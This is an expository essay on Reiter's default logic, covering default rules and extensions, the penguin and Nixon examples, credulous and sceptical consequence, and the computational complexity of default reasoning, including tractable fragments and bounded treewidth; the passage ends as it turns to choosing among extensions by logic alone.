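# Default logic under uncertainty: why it is intractable and how to choose among multiple extensions

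## Default rules, extensions and conflicting conclusions

Default logic is a formal system for drawing conclusions from rules that have exceptions, such as "birds normally fly". Lawyers, doctors and database designers all rely on such rules, and default logic remains one of the best-known ways to make them precise. Raymond Reiter set it out in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979), which appeared the following year in a special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* on non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an old conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), the field matured with that issue.

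### The bird that turns out to be a penguin

Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will normally conclude that Tweety flies, then drop that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. The first inference was not a mistake, and the person still believes that birds generally fly.

Classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, does not allow the second step. A conclusion follows from a set of premises if it is true in every situation where all the premises are true. Adding a premise can only rule out some of those situations, so the conclusion is still true in all the ones that remain. Anything that follows from a set of premises therefore still follows when more premises are added, a property called monotonicity.

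In *On Reasoning by Default*, Reiter (1978) tried two ways of expressing in classical logic that birds normally fly. The natural translation has three sentences: all birds fly, all penguins are birds, and no penguin flies. If any penguin exists, these sentences contradict each other, and every sentence follows from a contradiction. The alternative is to write the exceptions into the rule, so that every bird flies if it is not a penguin, not an ostrich, and so on. This removes the contradiction, but someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird can no longer conclude that Tweety flies, because they cannot prove that Tweety is not a penguin or an ostrich. Grouping the exceptions under a single word, "abnormal", does not help much. As Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007) point out in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, people can rarely complete the list of exceptions that would define the word, and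 even with a perfect definition they would usually lack the information to prove that a given individual is normal.

### Default rules

Reiter's remedy was to keep the firm facts as ordinary sentences and to turn the rules with exceptions into rules of inference. A default rule has the form

A : B / C

and permits the step "if A is believed and B is consistent with what is believed, conclude C". A is the prerequisite, B the justification and C the conclusion. The rule about birds becomes

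bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

where x stands for any individual, so that the line abbreviates one default for Tweety, one for Polly and so on. A default whose justification is the same as its conclusion, like this one, is a normal default. (Reiter allowed a rule several justifications; one is enough for everything below.) A default theory consists of a set W of facts and a set D of defaults.

A default's justification can be assumed without being known, as long as nothing believed contradicts it. *A Tutorial on Default Logics* (Antoniou, 1999) gives the example of German football organisers, who hold a match unless there is snow in the stadium. With the classical rule "if there is a match and no snow, it takes place", they would have to establish beforehand that no snow will fall, so they could never schedule a match in winter. With the default football : ¬snow / takesPlace, where ¬ means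 "not", they can plan the match as long as nothing they believe implies snow. This default is not normal, because its justification (no snow) differs from its conclusion (the match takes place).

The meaning of "normally" in such rules is less settled than the notation suggests. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, separated two senses of "most". "Most voters prefer Carter" reports a majority, and nobody would conclude from this that Maureen, a voter, prefers Carter. "Most birds fly" also describes a typical bird, so people do conclude that Polly, a bird, flies. They meant default logic for the second sense only. Antoniou adds a default that isn't based on frequency: the presumption of innocence, accused(x) : innocent(x) / innocent(x). Courts follow it because wrongly convicting someone is so bad, whatever share of defendants is guilty. Anyone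 who reads all defaults as statements of high probability has to leave this one out or explain it another way.

### Extensions

The condition "consistent with what is believed" is difficult to apply because those beliefs include conclusions from other defaults. Antoniou gives the example of a member of the Greens who also belongs to a motoring association. By one default, Greens normally dislike cars, and by another, members of the association normally like them. If a reasoner tests both justifications against the facts alone, both pass, and the reasoner ends up believing a contradiction. The reasoner has to test them against the finished set of beliefs, which the defaults are supposed to produce.

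Reiter called such a finished set an extension. It should contain the facts, everything that follows logically from its members, and the conclusion of every default that it does not block. These conditions are still too weak. For example, a theory might have no facts and only the default ⊤ : a / b, where ⊤ is a trivially true sentence, so the default needs no prerequisite. The set of all consequences of ¬a meets every condition, since ¬a blocks the default, but the theory gives no reason to believe ¬a.

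Reiter's definition excludes such groundless beliefs. For any set of sentences S, let Γ(S) be the smallest set that meets three conditions:

1. Γ(S) contains all the facts in W.
2. Γ(S) contains every classical consequence of its own members.
3. For every default A : B / C in D, if A is in Γ(S) and ¬B is not in S, then C is in Γ(S).

A set E is an extension exactly when Γ(E) = E. Mathematicians call such an E a fixed point of Γ.

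The third condition refers to two different sets. The prerequisite A must be in Γ(S), the set under construction, so the reasoner has to derive it from the facts and the defaults already applied. The justification B only has to be consistent with S, which is a guess at the final set of conclusions. The reasoner guesses S, uses it only to decide which justifications pass, derives everything that follows from the facts and the surviving defaults, and compares the result with S. In the example three paragraphs earlier, the guess containing ¬a blocks the only default, so the reasoner derives only logical truths and the guess fails.

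Reiter proved that every extension can be formed by adding the conclusions of some of the defaults to W and taking all the classical consequences of the result. With n defaults, there are therefore at most 2ⁿ guesses to test. Below, Cn(X) is the set of all classical consequences of X, and "flies" and "penguin" stand for the corresponding sentences about Tweety.

Suppose first that the only fact is that Tweety is a bird and the only default is the one about birds. The candidates are Cn(bird) and Cn(bird, flies). Neither contains ¬flies, so the default applies and Γ yields Cn(bird, flies) for both. Only the second candidate matches this result, so it is the only extension, and we conclude that Tweety flies.

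If we add the facts that Tweety is a penguin, all penguins are birds and no penguin flies, W alone implies ¬flies. The candidate Cn(W) therefore blocks the default, and Γ returns Cn(W), so this candidate is an extension. The other candidate, Cn(W, flies), is inconsistent and so contains every sentence, including ¬flies. It also blocks the default, and Γ again returns Cn(W), so this candidate is not an extension. In the only extension, Tweety does not fly. Adding premises has removed the conclusion that Tweety flies, which cannot happen in classical logic.

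The outcome changes if we replace "no penguin flies" with a second default, penguin : ¬flies / ¬flies. W then states only that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins are birds, and there are four candidate extensions.

| Candidate | Defaults that apply | Γ of the candidate | Extension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cn(W) | both | every sentence (a contradiction) | no |
| Cn(W, flies) | the bird default | Cn(W, flies) | yes |
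| Cn(W, ¬flies) | the penguin default | Cn(W, ¬flies) | yes |
| Cn(W, flies, ¬flies) | neither | Cn(W) | no |

The penguin flies in one of the two extensions, and Reiter's definition treats both extensions equally. Brewka and colleagues show the same pattern with a professor who is also a department chair, where professors normally teach and chairs normally do not. Most people would immediately choose the sensible extension by specificity, the principle that a rule about a narrower class overrides a conflicting rule about a wider one, but Reiter's definition does not use this principle.

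### A theory with no extension

A default theory can also have no extension. The standard example has no facts and one default, ⊤ : q / ¬q, which allows us to conclude ¬q if q is consistent with what is believed. Let E be any candidate extension. If E does not contain ¬q, the default applies and puts ¬q into Γ(E). If E contains ¬q, the default is blocked, and Γ(E) does not contain ¬q because nothing else could produce it. In both cases Γ(E) differs from E, so E is not a fixed point.

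Opinions differ on whether this is a defect. Antoniou describes one camp that regards such a default as nonsense and blames whoever wrote the rules, much as one would blame a programmer for a bug. The other camp wants a logic that tolerates faults, since rules gathered from many sources may each be sensible and still clash when combined.

Reiter proved that a theory containing only normal defaults always has at least one extension. He also claimed that every naturally occurring default is normal, but he and Criscuolo soon qualified this because of examples like the following. High school dropouts are typically adults, and adults are typically employed. If both rules are written as normal defaults, the theory for a dropout has a single extension, which contains the unwanted conclusion that the dropout is employed. One can repair the second rule by strengthening its justification, as in adult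 : employed ∧ ¬dropout / employed, where ∧ means "and". The repaired rule is no longer normal, and theories that contain such rules are not guaranteed to have an extension.

### Nixon, and two kinds of consequence

With the penguin, at least, everyone agrees which extension is better. The best-known case without that comfort concerns Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not:

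quaker : pacifist / pacifist

republican : ¬pacifist / ¬pacifist

Applying either default blocks the other, so there are two extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not. Specificity doesn't decide between them, because neither Quakers nor Republicans are a subclass of the other. Reiter and Criscuolo gave an early version of the example, with an unknown "John" in Nixon's place, and were inclined to assume nothing about John's views on war.

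Reiter had changed his view of such cases by then. In the 1978 paper he considered two rules, one permitting B if A is unprovable and the other permitting A if B is unprovable. Applying either rule first blocks the other, and Reiter judged theories whose theorems depend on the order of derivation "clearly unacceptable". Two years later he and Criscuolo described each extension as an acceptable set of beliefs about the world. Under the fixed-point definition, what had looked like a fault became a range of permitted answers. The multiple extension problem is that the definition does not determine which of them to believe.

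The number of extensions can grow quickly. Ten unrelated conflicts like the Nixon diamond, each between two defaults, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 extensions, one for each way of resolving all ten.

There are two standard ways to draw consequences from multiple extensions. A sentence is a credulous consequence of a default theory if it belongs to at least one extension, and a sceptical consequence if it belongs to every extension. "Nixon is a pacifist" and "Nixon is not a pacifist" are both credulous consequences, but their conjunction is not, because no extension contains it. The credulous consequences are therefore alternatives, and cannot all serve as one person's beliefs. Neither sentence is a sceptical consequence. "Nixon is a Quaker" is a sceptical consequence because it is one of the given facts. Sceptical consequences can also rest on defaults. If we added a third rule, that Republicans normally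 vote, both extensions would contain "Nixon votes".

Whether credulous or sceptical inference is appropriate depends partly on the task. In planning or diagnosis, Brewka and colleagues note, each extension may represent a separate solution, and the user then wants to see them one by one. Someone updating a stock of beliefs has more reason to accept only conclusions that hold in every extension. *Non-Monotonic S4F Standpoint Logic (Extended Version with Proofs)* (2025) still uses the distinction in a medical example, where two standpoints attach different diagnoses to the same disorder. A plain default theory for the example yields both diagnoses credulously and neither sceptically.

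Under sceptical consequence, a reasoner who adds a conclusion already reached to the facts can lose another conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example due to David Makinson, with no facts and two defaults, ⊤ : a / a and (a or b) : ¬a / ¬a. The only extension is Cn(a), so both a and "a or b" are sceptical consequences. If "a or b" is added as a fact, the second default no longer depends on the first for its prerequisite. This produces a second extension containing ¬a, so a is no longer a sceptical consequence.

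### Conditional probability

Probability theory handles the penguin differently. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of A, provided the probability of A is not zero. In a population of 1,000 birds, where 950 fly and the other 50 include all 20 penguins, a bird picked at random has P(flies | bird) = 0.95 and P(flies | penguin) = 0. Both figures are true at once, and a reasoner who learns that the bird is a penguin switches from the first to the second. Nixon remains a puzzle. If P(pacifist | Quaker) is 0.9 and P(pacifist | Republican) is 0.2, those two numbers alone do not determine P(pacifist | Quaker and Republican), which could be anywhere between 0 and 1 if few people belong to both groups.

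### Measuring how hard a question is

The other difficulty with default logic is computing its answers. Complexity theory measures this difficulty by how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Theorists consider these problems tractable.

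Satisfiability is the central example of a problem that seems to lie outside P. The problem is to decide whether a formula built from true-or-false letters with "and", "or" and "not" is true under some assignment of truth values. Fifty letters allow more than a quadrillion assignments, but checking any one of them takes only moments. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly, and coNP is the class for which every "no" answer has one. Whether a conclusion follows classically from some premises is a coNP question, since a single situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false proves that it does not follow. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates quickly into it, which makes it as hard as any of them. Satisfiability is complete for NP. Theorists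 expect that P and NP differ but have not proved it.

Σp2 and Πp2 are the classes one level above NP and coNP. They contain the problems that would be in NP and coNP, respectively, for a machine that could query a satisfiability solver and get each answer in a single step. A typical Σp2 question asks whether some setting of the letters x₁, x₂, … makes a formula true for every setting of the letters y₁, y₂, …, much like asking whether a chess player has a move that works against every reply. Checking a proposed setting of the x's requires solving a satisfiability problem, namely whether any setting of the y's makes the formula false. A typical Πp2 question asks whether, for every setting of the x's, some setting of the y's makes the formula true.

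Default logic over such formulas has this two-layered structure. To find an extension, a reasoner guesses which defaults apply, then uses the solver to check that their prerequisites follow and that their justifications are consistent with the result. Deciding whether a sentence is a credulous consequence is therefore in Σp2, and deciding whether it is a sceptical consequence is in Πp2. Both problems are complete for their classes, a result that *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Default Logic* (Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues, 2008) credits to Georg Gottlob.

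### Two difficulties and the rival responses

*Uncertainty and Incompleteness* (Bonissone, Cyrluk and colleagues, 1989), a paper from General Electric's research laboratory, opens with the two major difficulties in using default logics: "their intractability and the problem of selecting among multiple extensions". Either difficulty can occur without the other. Nixon's extensions are easy to work out by hand, but knowing them doesn't settle what to believe about him. A theory with thousands of interacting rules may have a single extension that no one can find in reasonable time. A remedy for one difficulty may leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

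Researchers have proposed several ways to handle conflicting extensions. Some rank the defaults. Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, preferred the more specific default, and *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (2026) still attaches priorities to Reiter's rules. Others accept only sceptical consequences. Bonissone and colleagues scored the extensions numerically and picked the best. Some researchers use logic programs whose rules allow several answers, and attach probabilities to them. Others interpret "birds normally fly" as a statement that the conditional probability of flying, given that something is a bird, is very close to 1. The most radical proposal replaces defaults with ordinary probability.

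## Why reasoning with defaults is computationally hard

A rule of classical inference depends only on its premises. Anyone who accepts "Tweety is a bird" and "all birds fly" can conclude that Tweety flies, whatever else they believe. A default, however, can be applied only if its justification is consistent with the whole set of beliefs. Selman and Kautz (1990), in *Model-Preference Default Theories*, compare Reiter's defaults to deductive rules with a "global (and perhaps non-computable)" condition of use. For first-order logic, which has variables and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", this condition is non-computable.

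### A check that no program can perform

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is a logical truth. A program can, however, list all possible proofs in order of length and stop when it finds one for the sentence. The program eventually stops if the sentence is a logical truth, but may run forever if it isn't. Logicians call such a problem semi-decidable.

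No program can confirm every consistent sentence of first-order logic. A sentence φ is consistent if there is no proof of ¬φ, and no search through proofs, however long, can establish that. Suppose some other program could confirm every consistent sentence. We could run it alongside the proof search for ¬φ, and one of the two would always stop. Together they would decide which sentences are logical truths, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible.

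A single default is enough to give default logic this problem. Take a theory with no facts and one default, ⊤ : φ / φ. If φ is consistent, the default applies and the only extension is Cn(φ). If φ is contradictory, the default is blocked and the only extension contains just the logical truths. So φ is a consequence of the theory exactly when φ is consistent, and no program can confirm all such consequences. First-order default logic is therefore not even semi-decidable, as Reiter recognised in the paper that introduced it. This result does not depend on conflicting rules, since the theory has one normal default and one extension. A program that must give an answer has to stop searching at some point, and may then assume something that its facts refute.

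Selman and Kautz found this intractability especially awkward because defaults were supposed to save effort. They credit Hector Levesque with the idea that a reasoner could use defaults to fill the gaps in its knowledge, then answer questions by simple lookup. This makes little sense if filling the gaps takes more computation than the deductions it replaces.

### Guessing an extension and checking it

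In propositional logic, formulas contain only finitely many true-or-false letters, so every consistency check terminates and the remaining question is how long the reasoning takes. Gottlob (1992), in *Complexity Results for Nonmonotonic Logics*, and Stillman (1992), in *The Complexity of Propositional Default Logics*, independently proved the results already mentioned, that credulous reasoning is Σp2-complete and sceptical reasoning is Πp2-complete. Deciding whether a theory has any extension is also Σp2-complete.

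Half of each result is an upper bound, which says that the problem is no harder than its class. A list of the defaults that apply is enough to identify an extension, as Beyersdorff and colleagues note. To decide whether φ is a credulous consequence of a theory with facts W and n defaults, a machine with a satisfiability solver can proceed as follows:

1. Guess a set G of defaults, and let E be the set of all consequences of W and the conclusions of G.
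2. Ask the solver which defaults have a justification consistent with E, and discard the rest.
3. Start again from W alone. Add the conclusion of every remaining default whose prerequisite follows from what has accumulated so far, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. Accept E if the defaults applied in step 3 are exactly those in G, then ask the solver whether φ follows from E.

Step 3 computes Γ(E), so any E that passes is a fixed point and hence an extension. Every extension also passes for some guess, namely the set of defaults that apply in it. With 100 defaults, the procedure makes at most 5,151 solver calls: 100 consistency checks, at most 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 prerequisite checks, and one final query. This count leaves out the search for a right guess, because the definition of Σp2 lets the machine guess correctly without searching. A real computer would have to find a right guess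 among the 2¹⁰⁰ subsets of the defaults, which number more than 10³⁰.

For sceptical reasoning, the same machine guesses an extension that does not contain φ. Such an extension is a short proof that the answer is "no", so the problem is in Πp2.

### Turning truth assignments into extensions

The other half of the result is that credulous reasoning is at least as hard as every problem in Σp2. To prove this, it is enough to translate one Σp2-complete problem into credulous reasoning. The natural choice is the typical Σp2 problem of deciding whether some setting of the letters in a group X makes a formula φ true for every setting of its remaining letters, Y.

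The translation uses no facts and two defaults for each letter x in X:

⊤ : x / x

⊤ : ¬x / ¬x

Each pair is a small Nixon diamond. A literal is a letter or its negation, and σ denotes any set containing exactly one literal, x or ¬x, for each letter x in X. The claim is that the extensions of this theory are exactly the sets Cn(σ).

Let E be an extension. E must be consistent, because an inconsistent set contains the negation of every justification, which would block all the defaults and leave only logical truths in Γ(E). For each x in X, E must also contain x or ¬x. Otherwise both defaults for x would apply and Γ(E) would contain a contradiction, which E does not. Since E is consistent, it contains exactly one of the two literals. The default for that literal applies and the opposite one is blocked, so Γ(E) = Cn(σ) for the corresponding σ. Conversely, for any σ, the defaults that apply when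 we test Cn(σ) are those for the literals in σ, so Γ(Cn(σ)) = Cn(σ).

The formula φ belongs to Cn(σ) if it is true in every situation that makes the literals in σ true. Because σ does not set the letters in Y, these situations include every setting of Y. So φ belongs to some extension exactly when some setting of X makes φ true for every setting of Y. Writing two short defaults per letter takes almost no time, so a fast method for credulous reasoning would give a fast method for every problem in Σp2. The defaults are all normal, which confirms Stillman's observation that reasoning with defaults is hard even without exotic rules.

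For example, suppose X contains only x, Y contains only y, and φ is (x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y), where ∨ means "or". There are then two defaults and two extensions.

| Extension | φ when y is true | φ when y is false | Does φ belong to the extension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cn(x) | true | true | yes |
| Cn(¬x) | false | false | no |

Setting x to true makes φ true for both values of y, so φ is a credulous consequence. If we change the second half of φ to (¬x ∨ ¬y), φ is true when exactly one of x and y is true. It is still satisfiable, but for each value of x, one value of y makes it false, so it belongs to neither extension.

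Sceptical reasoning needs two more defaults, with a new letter p:

φ : p / p

⊤ : ¬p / ¬p

If φ belongs to Cn(σ), both new defaults are available and conflict, so Cn(σ) splits into two extensions, one with p and one with ¬p. If φ does not belong to Cn(σ), the rule for p lacks its prerequisite, and adding ¬p cannot supply it because p does not occur in φ. The only extension with this σ then contains ¬p. So ¬p belongs to every extension exactly when no setting of X makes φ true for every setting of Y. The sceptical question is the Σp2 question with "yes" and "no" exchanged, which makes it Πp2-hard. The worked example has three extensions, Cn(x, p), Cn(x, ¬p) and Cn(¬x, ¬p). The first lacks ¬p, so ¬p is not a sceptical consequence.

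A theory with only normal defaults always has an extension, so deciding whether one exists is trivial. The question becomes hard if we add to the original pairs the default ⊤ : ¬φ / φ, which has the same form as the self-defeating default ⊤ : q / ¬q. If Cn(σ) contains φ, the new default is blocked and Cn(σ) remains an extension. If it doesn't, the default applies and adds φ. But adding φ to the candidate blocks the default, and nothing else produces φ, so neither candidate is an extension. The theory therefore has an extension exactly when some setting of X makes φ true for every setting of Y. Stillman obtained the same hardness result for semi-normal defaults, whose justification includes the conclusion, such as the repaired rule that adults who are not dropouts are typically employed.

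A complete description of the world does not make reasoning with defaults easier. In classical logic, one can quickly check whether a given assignment of truth values satisfies the premises. In default logic, the corresponding problem is to check whether the assignment satisfies some extension. Thomas and Vollmer report in their survey *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* that Liberatore and Schaerf proved this problem is also Σp2-complete.

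### Two sources of hardness

In the proof, choosing a combination of defaults corresponds to "some setting of X", and testing what follows from that combination corresponds to "every setting of Y". Either step is difficult even without the other.

To isolate the choice, suppose that every formula in the theory is a single literal. Checking consistency then means looking for the opposite literal in a list. Thomas and Vollmer nevertheless translate satisfiability into the existence of an extension. They start with the pairs ⊤ : x / x and ⊤ : ¬x / ¬x for all letters, so that every extension must settle every letter. For each condition in the formula, say a ∨ b ∨ c, they add the default

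¬a : ¬b / c

If a candidate makes a, b or c true, this default is blocked, lacks its prerequisite, or is redundant. If the candidate makes all three false, the default applies and adds c, which contradicts the candidate. The surviving candidates are exactly the assignments that satisfy the formula. Deciding whether any candidate survives is NP-complete, although checking a single candidate is easy.

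In some default theories, every formula is true when all propositional letters are true, as with formulas built only from "and" and "or". No justification can then conflict with anything, because the all-true assignment satisfies the facts, justifications and conclusions together. Each default applies as soon as its prerequisite follows, and there is exactly one extension. Beyersdorff and colleagues showed that reasoning in such theories is still coNP-complete. The remaining difficulty is that of deciding ordinary propositional entailment.

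Chapdelaine and colleagues classified theories by the types of constraint allowed in their formulas, and Thomas and Vollmer survey their results. For credulous reasoning, the classification has one entry for each combination of the two sources.

| | Conflicts between defaults possible | All-true or all-false situation satisfies everything |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment hard | Σp2-complete | coNP-complete |
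| Entailment easy | NP-complete | polynomial time |

Four families of constraint are called "entailment easy", including Horn clauses and clauses with at most two literals. A clause is a set of literals joined by "or", and a Horn clause has at most one literal without a negation. For example, "penguins are birds" is the Horn clause ¬penguin ∨ bird.

Marek, Rajasekar and Truszczyński, in *Complexity of computing with extended propositional logic programs*, had earlier proved a general version of the step from the top row to the bottom one. Whenever a polynomial algorithm decides entailment for the permitted formulas, default reasoning drops to NP or coNP. They also found that clauses of three literals are enough to restore the full Σp2 and Πp2 hardness. Their method names each part of φ with a new letter and uses short clauses to state how the letters depend on one another. If e names "a and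 b", for example, the clauses are ¬e ∨ a, ¬e ∨ b and e ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b. Deciding whether φ belongs to an extension then reduces to deciding whether a single letter does.

### What simpler rules buy

Conflicts alone make the problem NP-hard, even when the formulas are simple, so researchers have looked for restrictions on the rules themselves. *Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics* (Rintanen, 1998) collects results that Kautz and Selman published in 1991 for theories whose facts are literals. The most favourable results are for rules with two letters, p : q / q and p : ¬q / ¬q, which include the rules about Nixon. With only these rules, both credulous and sceptical reasoning take polynomial time.

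If prerequisites may join several letters with "and", as in p₁ ∧ p₂ : q / q, credulous reasoning stays easy but sceptical reasoning becomes coNP-hard. This is because a credulous reasoner may resolve conflicts in whatever way suits the question, while a sceptical reasoner has to rule out every combination of choices that avoids the conclusion. All prerequisites are positive, so negative conclusions never help to apply a rule. To find out whether q belongs to some extension, the credulous reasoner applies all the rules with positive conclusions, except those the facts block, and sees whether q appears. To find out whether ¬q does, the reasoner leaves out the rules that conclude q, does the same, and checks whether some rule for ¬q can be used. Because the defaults are normal, conclusions reached in either way always belong to some full extension.

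Sceptical reasoning is also coNP-hard when rules contain a third letter, as in p : q ∧ ¬r / q. Reiter and Criscuolo needed a rule of this form, adult : employed ∧ ¬dropout / employed, to avoid concluding that dropouts have jobs. Writing exceptions into rules gives better conclusions, but sceptical reasoning with such rules has no algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the worst case, unless P = NP.

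The complexity of default reasoning depends on the form of the facts as well as the rules. Rintanen proved that sceptical reasoning is coNP-hard even when every default has the form ⊤ : q / q, provided the facts may include two-literal Horn clauses such as "penguins are birds". Stillman had already shown, as Rintanen reports, that none of the standard restrictions on rules makes credulous reasoning tractable once the facts may include arbitrary Horn clauses. Zhao and Ding studied theories in which the facts are literals and the parts of a default may be conjunctions of two-literal clauses. In these theories, deciding whether a literal belongs to at least one extension takes polynomial time, but deciding whether it belongs to all of them is coNP-complete.

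Another line of work restricts how rules interfere with one another. Imagine three neighbours, each of whom comes to a party unless the next one does:

⊤ : anna ∧ ¬ben / anna

⊤ : ben ∧ ¬carla / ben

⊤ : carla ∧ ¬anna / carla

This theory has no extension. If only Anna comes, nothing keeps Ben away, and if Anna and Ben both come, Anna's rule is blocked. If we draw an arrow from one default to another whenever the conclusion of the first contradicts the justification of the second, the three rules form a cycle of length three. Two guests who avoid each other form a cycle of length two and produce two extensions, one for each guest. Papadimitriou and Sideri proved in *On finding extensions of default theories* (1992) that a theory without odd cycles always has an extension and that an algorithm can find one efficiently. When odd cycles are allowed, deciding whether an extension exists is NP-complete,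 even for defaults with no prerequisites and at most two literals each.

Even when one extension is easy to find, questions about the others can be hard. Dimopoulos, Magirou and Papadimitriou (1993), in *On Kernels, Defaults and Even Graphs*, studied theories without odd cycles whose defaults have no prerequisites and contain only conjunctions of literals. An algorithm can find a "standard" extension of these theories in linear time by taking alternate defaults around each cycle. But deciding whether any non-standard extensions exist, or whether a given default is applied in any extension, is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the most cautious standard extension, the one that applies the fewest defaults, or even one that applies at most a million times that number. The theory in the hardness proof above, with its pairs ⊤ : x / x and ⊤ : ¬x / ¬x, also has no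 odd cycles.

Beyersdorff and colleagues took the most systematic approach and classified default logic for every possible set of connectives. Their principal cases are these:

| Connectives permitted in formulas | Does an extension exist? | Credulous | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and", "or", "not" | Σp2-complete | Σp2-complete | Πp2-complete |
| "and", "or", the constant "false" | Δp2-complete | Δp2-complete | Δp2-complete |
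| "and", "or" | always, exactly one | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| "not" only | NP-complete | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| "and" only, or "or" only | always, exactly one | polynomial time | polynomial time |

Δp2 is the class of problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time with a satisfiability solver and no guessing. The theories in the second row fit this class because they have at most one extension. A program can build that extension rule by rule, although each query to the solver may depend on the answers to earlier ones. A theory of this kind can have no extension because the constant "false" allows a rule to conclude a contradiction. Conflicts require little expressive power. In the row for "not", formulas can't join two letters, yet the reasoner may still face exponentially many combinations of defaults.

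The difficulty also arises outside Reiter's definition. Selman and Kautz replaced extensions with a preference among complete situations. The default "birds normally fly", for example, makes a situation in which a bird flies preferable to an otherwise identical one in which it doesn't. In the general version of their system, finding a situation to which no other is strictly preferred is NP-hard.

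### Theories shaped like trees

Restricting the form of rules excludes many useful theories, even ones that are easy to reason with. Treewidth instead measures how tangled the connections in a theory are. One draws a graph whose points are the letters and the defaults, then covers it with overlapping sets of points, called bags, arranged in a tree. Every connection must lie inside some bag, and the bags that contain any given point must form a connected part of the tree. The width is the size of the largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of the graph is the smallest width of any such arrangement. A tree has treewidth 1, and a graph in which all n points are connected to one another has treewidth n − 1.

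Meier, Schmidt and colleagues (2011), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Default Logic and Autoepistemic Logic*, showed that for any fixed treewidth, an algorithm can decide whether an extension exists in time that grows linearly with the size of the theory. They used a theorem by Bruno Courcelle that gives such an algorithm for any graph property that a certain logical language can express. They also showed that for a wide range of other measures, fixing the measure does not give a polynomial algorithm unless P = NP, even when the defaults contain only literals. The theories they used to show this have unbounded treewidth.

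Courcelle's theorem leaves open how the time grows with the treewidth, and the growth can be enormous. Fichte, Hecher and Schindler (2017), in *Default Logic and Bounded Treewidth*, estimated that the earlier result involves at least five stacked exponentials. Their own algorithm needs three. One of their examples has two defaults:

⊤ : a / a ∨ b

⊤ : ¬a / ¬b

The algorithm covers this theory with two bags of three points, each containing a, b and one of the defaults. It examines each bag separately, keeps a table of partial solutions, and combines those that agree on a and b. No combination yields a full solution here. If both defaults apply, a follows from their conclusions and contradicts the second default's justification. If only the first applies, nothing blocks the second, so it must apply too.

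The three exponentials come from what the tables have to record. A bag with k letters allows 2ᵏ truth assignments, and checking what follows from a partial solution requires sets of assignments, of which there are 2 to the power 2ᵏ. The algorithm must also exclude groundless beliefs, so for each partial solution it keeps a collection of smaller rivals, described by such sets in turn. The resulting bound on the running time is proportional to the size of the theory multiplied by

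2^(2^(2^(k+4)))

where k is now the treewidth. For k = 1 the multiplier is 2 to the power 2³², a number with about 1.3 billion digits. "Linear time" is a true description of this algorithm and, taken alone, a misleading one.

*Lower Bounds for QBFs of Bounded Treewidth* (Fichte, Hecher and Pfandler, 2019) gives a lower bound on the time needed to evaluate formulas with alternating layers of "some setting" and "every setting". It assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture that satisfiability takes time exponential in the number of letters in the worst case. Under this hypothesis, each layer adds one exponential in the treewidth to the running time, so a formula of the form "some X, every Y" needs roughly two. The bound also applies to default logic, because the translation into defaults attaches only a few small rules to each letter and so barely changes the treewidth.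 An algorithm for default logic might therefore avoid one of the three exponentials, but not two.

Another measure is how many letters one must fix to leave the rest of the theory in a tractable class. A set of letters that does this is called a backdoor. Fichte and colleagues cite an earlier result that deciding whether an extension exists takes polynomial time when a theory has a small backdoor into certain tractable classes.

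### Hard in the worst case

Completeness results describe the hardest theories of a given size. Unless P = NP, no program answers every default question in polynomial time. If the levels above NP also differ from NP, as theorists expect, no quick translation turns every default question into a single satisfiability question, so a program must call its solver repeatedly or use a more elaborate method. Faster hardware helps little. Selman and Kautz considered a parallel machine with as many processors as the brain has neurons. With 86 billion processors, such a machine could search all truth assignments for only about 36 more letters than a single processor could in the same time, since 2³⁶ is about 69 billion.

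A particular rule base may still be easy to reason with. In the hardness proof, every letter in X is the subject of an unresolved conflict, and φ depends on all of them at once. A theory with 1,000 defaults may contain only ten independent two-way conflicts, and a program can then examine all the extensions one by one. Priorities can remove some conflicts, but they do not always reduce the computation needed.

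Dimopoulos and colleagues tested how much the difficulty depends on the structure of the conflicts. Their algorithm looks for a small set of defaults whose removal breaks every cycle, tries the possible choices for those defaults, and works out the rest directly. Its running time grows exponentially only with the size of that set. In tests on ten graphs of 100 defaults at each density, finding all extensions took an average of 6.6 seconds on a VAX computer when 5% of the possible connections were present. The time rose to 69 seconds at 15% and fell to 19 seconds at 45%, because in a dense graph each chosen default rules out many others. They expected the graphs of real theories to be sparse, but the experiment did not test this on actual rule bases.

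Rintanen thought the tractable classes were often too restrictive to be useful, and was more hopeful about better programs. By 1998, new implementation techniques had already made it possible to solve problems that were previously infeasible. Fichte and colleagues thought their algorithm was worth implementing despite its worst-case bound, because related methods with poor worst-case guarantees had worked well in practice.

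A user can also do most of the computation in advance. Zhao and Liberatore (2003), in *Complexity of the Unique Extension Problem in Default Logic*, point out that if a theory has a single extension, the user can replace its defaults with the conclusions of those that generate the extension. Each later question is then an ordinary propositional entailment problem, which a satisfiability solver can answer in one call. This works only while the facts stay the same, because a new fact can block a default whose conclusion has already been added.

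## Choosing among extensions by logic alone

A program that has computed every extension of a theory still needs a basis for choosing one. Many logicians have looked for it in the structure of the rules or in a stated ordering of them, without using numbers. This seems right for the penguin example, where anyone who understands the two rules can see which should take precedence. In 1986, however, an unwanted extension turned up in a theory where nobody expected a conflict.

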